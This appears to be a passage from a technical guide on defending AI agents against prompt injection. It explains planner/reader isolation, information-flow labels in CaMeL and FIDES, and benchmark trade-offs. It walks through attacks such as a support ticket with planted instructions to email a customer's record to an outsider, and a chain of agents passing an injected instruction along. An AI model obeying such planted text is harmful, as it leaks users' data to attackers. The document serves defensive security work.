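A less restrictive design has the agent plan its calls before it reads any untrusted text. An assistant told to send today's schedule to John can commit to two calls, one that reads the calendar and one that emails John. Text planted in the calendar then cannot add another recipient, though it can still change the body of the email. The plan therefore has to fix the important values as well as the calls. If the shop's agent plans to read a ticket and then refund the amount it states, whoever wrote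 the ticket sets the amount.

The dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses one model as a planner and another as a reader. The planner receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls. When the task involves untrusted text, ordinary software stores the text under a name and has the reader process it. The planner can refer to the stored text by name, for instance to put it in an email, but never receives the text itself.

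Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their patterns to a furniture shop's customer-service chatbot, which answers product questions, files returns, schedules installations and cancels orders. They assume that its reference material comes from the company's own staff and contains no product reviews, and they rely on authentication to protect other customers' orders. Two risks remain. A scammer might persuade a customer to paste in a prompt that leaks the customer's own data through a link or an image. A prankster might also get the chatbot to insult the company, then publish a screenshot.

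They consider three designs:

- A classifier can reject messages that aren't about furniture, but it makes one decision per message, so an attacker can combine a furniture question with something else.
- The software can compare each message with a list of expected requests and run the closest match. This is safer, but it turns away honest customers whose requests the developers did not foresee.
- After the model has turned the message into a query, the software can delete the message, so that it cannot influence how the model presents the result.

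The case study is a design exercise without measurements. It treats staying on topic as the largest problem, which suits a chatbot whose actions customers could take on the website anyway. None of the three designs addresses the harder case of a tool that issues refunds based on the customer's word.

### Labels that follow the data

Even when the planner is separated from the reader, planted text can still change the data the planner acts on, as Google DeepMind's researchers pointed out when they introduced a system called CaMeL. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the problem with their example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the reader extracts Bob's email address from the meeting notes. If someone has planted instructions in the notes, the reader may return the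 attacker's address instead, and the planner will send the document there without having read the planted text.

CaMeL closes the gap by keeping track of where each value came from:

1. The planner receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program in a restricted version of the programming language Python.
2. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program. When a line needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the reader, which has to return a particular type of value, such as an email address.
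3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it. Anything the program derives from that value inherits the tags, so the address from the notes counts as untrusted.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The policy might always allow reading but allow email only to trusted addresses, and otherwise ask the user to approve.

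The plan can contain branches, such as one for a delivered parcel and one for a lost parcel. Untrusted text can influence which branch runs, but it cannot add a new one.

Microsoft's FIDES relies on similar tracking but lets the planner work step by step. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. If the software combines *x* and *y* to make *z*, then *z* is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are, and

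readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Two rules then determine which calls can run. A consequential call must come from a trusted context, meaning the planner has read nothing untrusted. A call that sends data *z* to recipients *R* must satisfy *R* ⊆ readers(*z*), so that every recipient is allowed to read the data. Companies can require either rule or both, depending on the tool.

FIDES hides a field from the planner only if the field would make the planner's context less trusted, so the planner still sees trusted data such as dates. The planner can open a hidden field, but its whole context then becomes untrusted and the policy blocks any later consequential calls. A safer option is to have the reader answer a narrow question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, too little to hold an attacker's address, so the policy can let the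 planner see it.

### One poisoned ticket, step by step

Suppose a stranger submits ticket 907 through the shop's public support form. The ticket complains about a broken lamp, but it also contains instructions for an AI agent to email the customer's record to an outside address. An employee asks the shop's staff agent to summarize ticket 907 and order 48213, then email the summary to the returns team.

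1. The planner receives only the employee's request. It generates calls to fetch the ticket and the order.
2. The software labels the ticket text untrusted, because anyone can fill in the form, and readable by staff. It stores the text under the name TICKET and shows the planner only the name. It labels the order's fixed fields trusted, and readable by staff and customer 7730.
3. The planner has the reader summarize both. The reader takes in the planted instructions and may try to follow them, but it has no tools, so it can only produce text.
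4. The software stores the result as SUMMARY. It is untrusted because the ticket is. Its permitted readers are {staff} ∩ {staff, customer 7730}, which leaves only staff.
5. The planner generates an email to the returns team with SUMMARY as the body. The policy allows it.

Now suppose the employee is in a hurry and tells the agent to do whatever ticket 907 asks. CaMeL could not carry out such an open-ended request, because the planner has to write its program before anything reads the ticket. With FIDES, the planner could open TICKET, read the planted instructions and generate the email the stranger wanted. The policy would treat the two emails differently:

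| Check | Summary to the returns team | Order record to the outside address |
|---|---|---|
| What the planner had read | The employee's request and trusted fields | The ticket text as well |
| Does the call come from a trusted context? | Yes | No |
| May every recipient read the contents? | Yes | No |
| Result | The email goes out | The policy blocks the call |

The policy blocks the call even though the stranger fooled the planner completely. But the summary in the permitted email may still contain a false claim, such as that a manager has approved a $500 refund, or a link that leaks the order details when someone clicks it. The shop should therefore strip links from such summaries and apply its usual checks to any refund they mention.

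### Security and task success side by side

Researchers have mostly tested these systems on AgentDojo, the benchmark used for Progent and AgenTRIM. Costa and colleagues ran FIDES there with GPT-4o. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested CaMeL and nine other defences on its banking, messaging and travel tasks. The table shows the results against fixed attacks that researchers had written in advance:

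| System and model | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 152 | 0 | 84% | 50% |
| CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% | 0.3% | 63.2% | 28.1% |
| CaMeL, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 70.2% | 40.4% |

The first row gives numbers of attacks, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, and its task figures are averages over four areas. Both systems stopped nearly all attacks, but agents using them failed at many ordinary tasks. The Haiku result supports isolation least, because CaMeL lowered task success by 30 percentage points to stop attacks that almost never worked even without it.

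However, fixed attacks make other defences look better than they are. Ma and colleagues also used a language model to revise each attack based on whether earlier versions had succeeded. PIGuard, a filter that blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, let through 28.0% of the revised ones. CaMeL doesn't try to recognize attacks by their wording, so rewording them helps much less against it. It was the most effective defence overall, but with GPT-5.4-mini, 5.0% of the fixed attacks on travel tasks still succeeded.

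A careful designer would want to block some of the lost tasks. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the FIDES policy forbids. Costa and colleagues also tested a plain agent that had to obey the same policy without hiding any text from its planner. It completed 42% of tasks, so hiding the text recovered about 8 percentage points.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Microsoft, argues that the usual comparison is unfair because FIDES gets no human help, while the unprotected agent acts as if somebody had approved everything it does. In practice, many companies require approval for consequential actions. The paper therefore measures the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most *k* approvals. At *k* = 0, with OpenAI's o3-mini model, FIDES completed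 50.1% of tasks, about twice the 24.3% completed by a plain agent that needs approval for every consequential action.

Their improved version, Prudentia, reached 59.1%. It tells the planner what the policies are and makes it justify opening a hidden text. It can also ask a person to vouch for a text once, so a to-do list with ten items needs one approval instead of one for each resulting action. This assumes that the person will notice planted instructions, and a single mistaken approval allows all ten actions.

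Isolation need not reduce task success when the right actions don't depend on the untrusted text. In a test where agents had to comment on or upvote posts on imitation websites, text planted by outsiders diverted the plain agents in 14.6–61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. Prudentia stopped every attack without needing approvals, and it completed at least as many tasks as the plain agent because the planted text no longer diverted it.

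Stronger models also lose less task success under CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested it on industrial maintenance jobs that a coordinating agent divides among specialized agents. Task success fell by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers switched off CaMeL's data policies for these tests, and a company that uses them would probably see a larger drop. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL was also significantly slower than lightweight prompt or filter defences, partly because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls.

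On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, the same researchers found that CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of the improvement came from two older models. Without CaMeL, 1.5% of attacks on Fable 5 succeeded, and none of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 did. The attacks were again fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 might not resist attackers who adapt.

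A company with a strong model therefore accepts a definite loss in task success to remove a risk it can't measure well. That seems worthwhile for an agent that can change an account's email address, but harder to justify for one that can only issue store credit up to a low limit.

### When one agent instructs another

The attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL all exploited the same weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate it with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinator gets information about job applicants from a database agent and has a notification agent send a summary to a colleague. Someone has planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator's planner never receives it, but the coordinator's program pastes the summary, including the instruction, into its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treats that message as its user's request,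 so its planner takes the planted instruction as genuine, and the agent emails the applicants' details to an outsider.

The shop would have this problem if its ticket agent passed summaries to a separate refund agent. The fix is to send instructions and data through separate channels, and to have the interpreter reject any instruction that contains text from a tool. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded, and task success fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

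### Who decides what to trust

Labels protect the shop only if they are correct. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The shop can't do the same because it doesn't know which fields future attacks will use. Its developers might trust everything in the order database because the company owns it, yet customers write the delivery notes stored there. It would be better to label each field by who can write to it. Even then, the false offer number that De Ceukelaire planted through a profile picture would have been labelled as trusted if the developers had assumed that only staff could create offers.

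Somebody also has to write a policy for each tool and update it when the tool changes. Willison, who has worked on web security for two decades, is nervous about any design that makes ordinary users think about these policies. In the shop, the developers can write them in advance, which is easier for five tools than for 160.

Keeping untrusted text away from privileged calls limits flexible conversation most. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failed tasks failed because the model had to write its plan before it saw the data, and the need for another step became clear only later. Some agents also returned data for the wrong machine or date, and the fixed plan continued with that data. In the shop, a customer might ask about reviews and then request a refund in the same chat. If the planner has opened a review, the policy will block the refund until the software starts a fresh context,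 and the customer may have to explain the problem again.

The shop can limit the failures that isolation causes by isolating only the text that needs it. Suppose 3,600 of its 4,000 daily chats concern parcels and refunds, which the agent can handle from fixed fields, and the other 400 involve other people's text. If isolation makes the agent fail in an extra quarter of the chats it covers, using it in every chat adds 1,000 failures a day, while using it only in those 400 adds 100.

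### The customer's own message

CaMeL and FIDES both assume that the user is honest. This is reasonable for an office assistant, whose user gains little by attacking their own mailbox. In a shop's public chat, the customer's message is both the legitimate instruction and the untrusted input. If the shop labels the message trusted and a customer falsely claims that a box arrived empty, the system plans and issues the refund, and no rule blocks it. If the shop labels the message untrusted, the policy blocks every refund a customer requests.

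Costa and colleagues mention a finer label that helps with part of this. Instead of marking data as trusted or untrusted, the software records everyone who could have written it. When it combines two pieces of data, it takes the union of their writers. Let *W* be the set of people whose text could have influenced a call. For a refund on an order that belongs to customer 7730, the shop could require

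*W* ⊆ {shop, customer 7730}

Customer 7730 can then request a refund on their own order. If the planner has opened a review by customer 5519, *W* includes customer 5519 and the policy blocks the refund. If customer 7730 asks about order 48214, which belongs to customer 8112, the policy for that order doesn't list customer 7730, so it blocks the call too.

The label therefore combines two checks that Surapani and colleagues keep separate but want the software to make together at every call. The first is who holds the authority for an action, and the second is whether the text that prompted the action may use that authority. Isolation covers only the second. Without an authorization check, a stranger could ask for someone else's order in a clean context, and the planner would fetch it.

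The rule also depends on the login. A thief with customer 7730's password counts as customer 7730, and a guest has no identity to put in the set. Knowing who wrote a message also doesn't show whether it is true. For the empty box, the shop still needs evidence from another source, such as the courier's record of the parcel's weight, and a cap on what it pays without such evidence.
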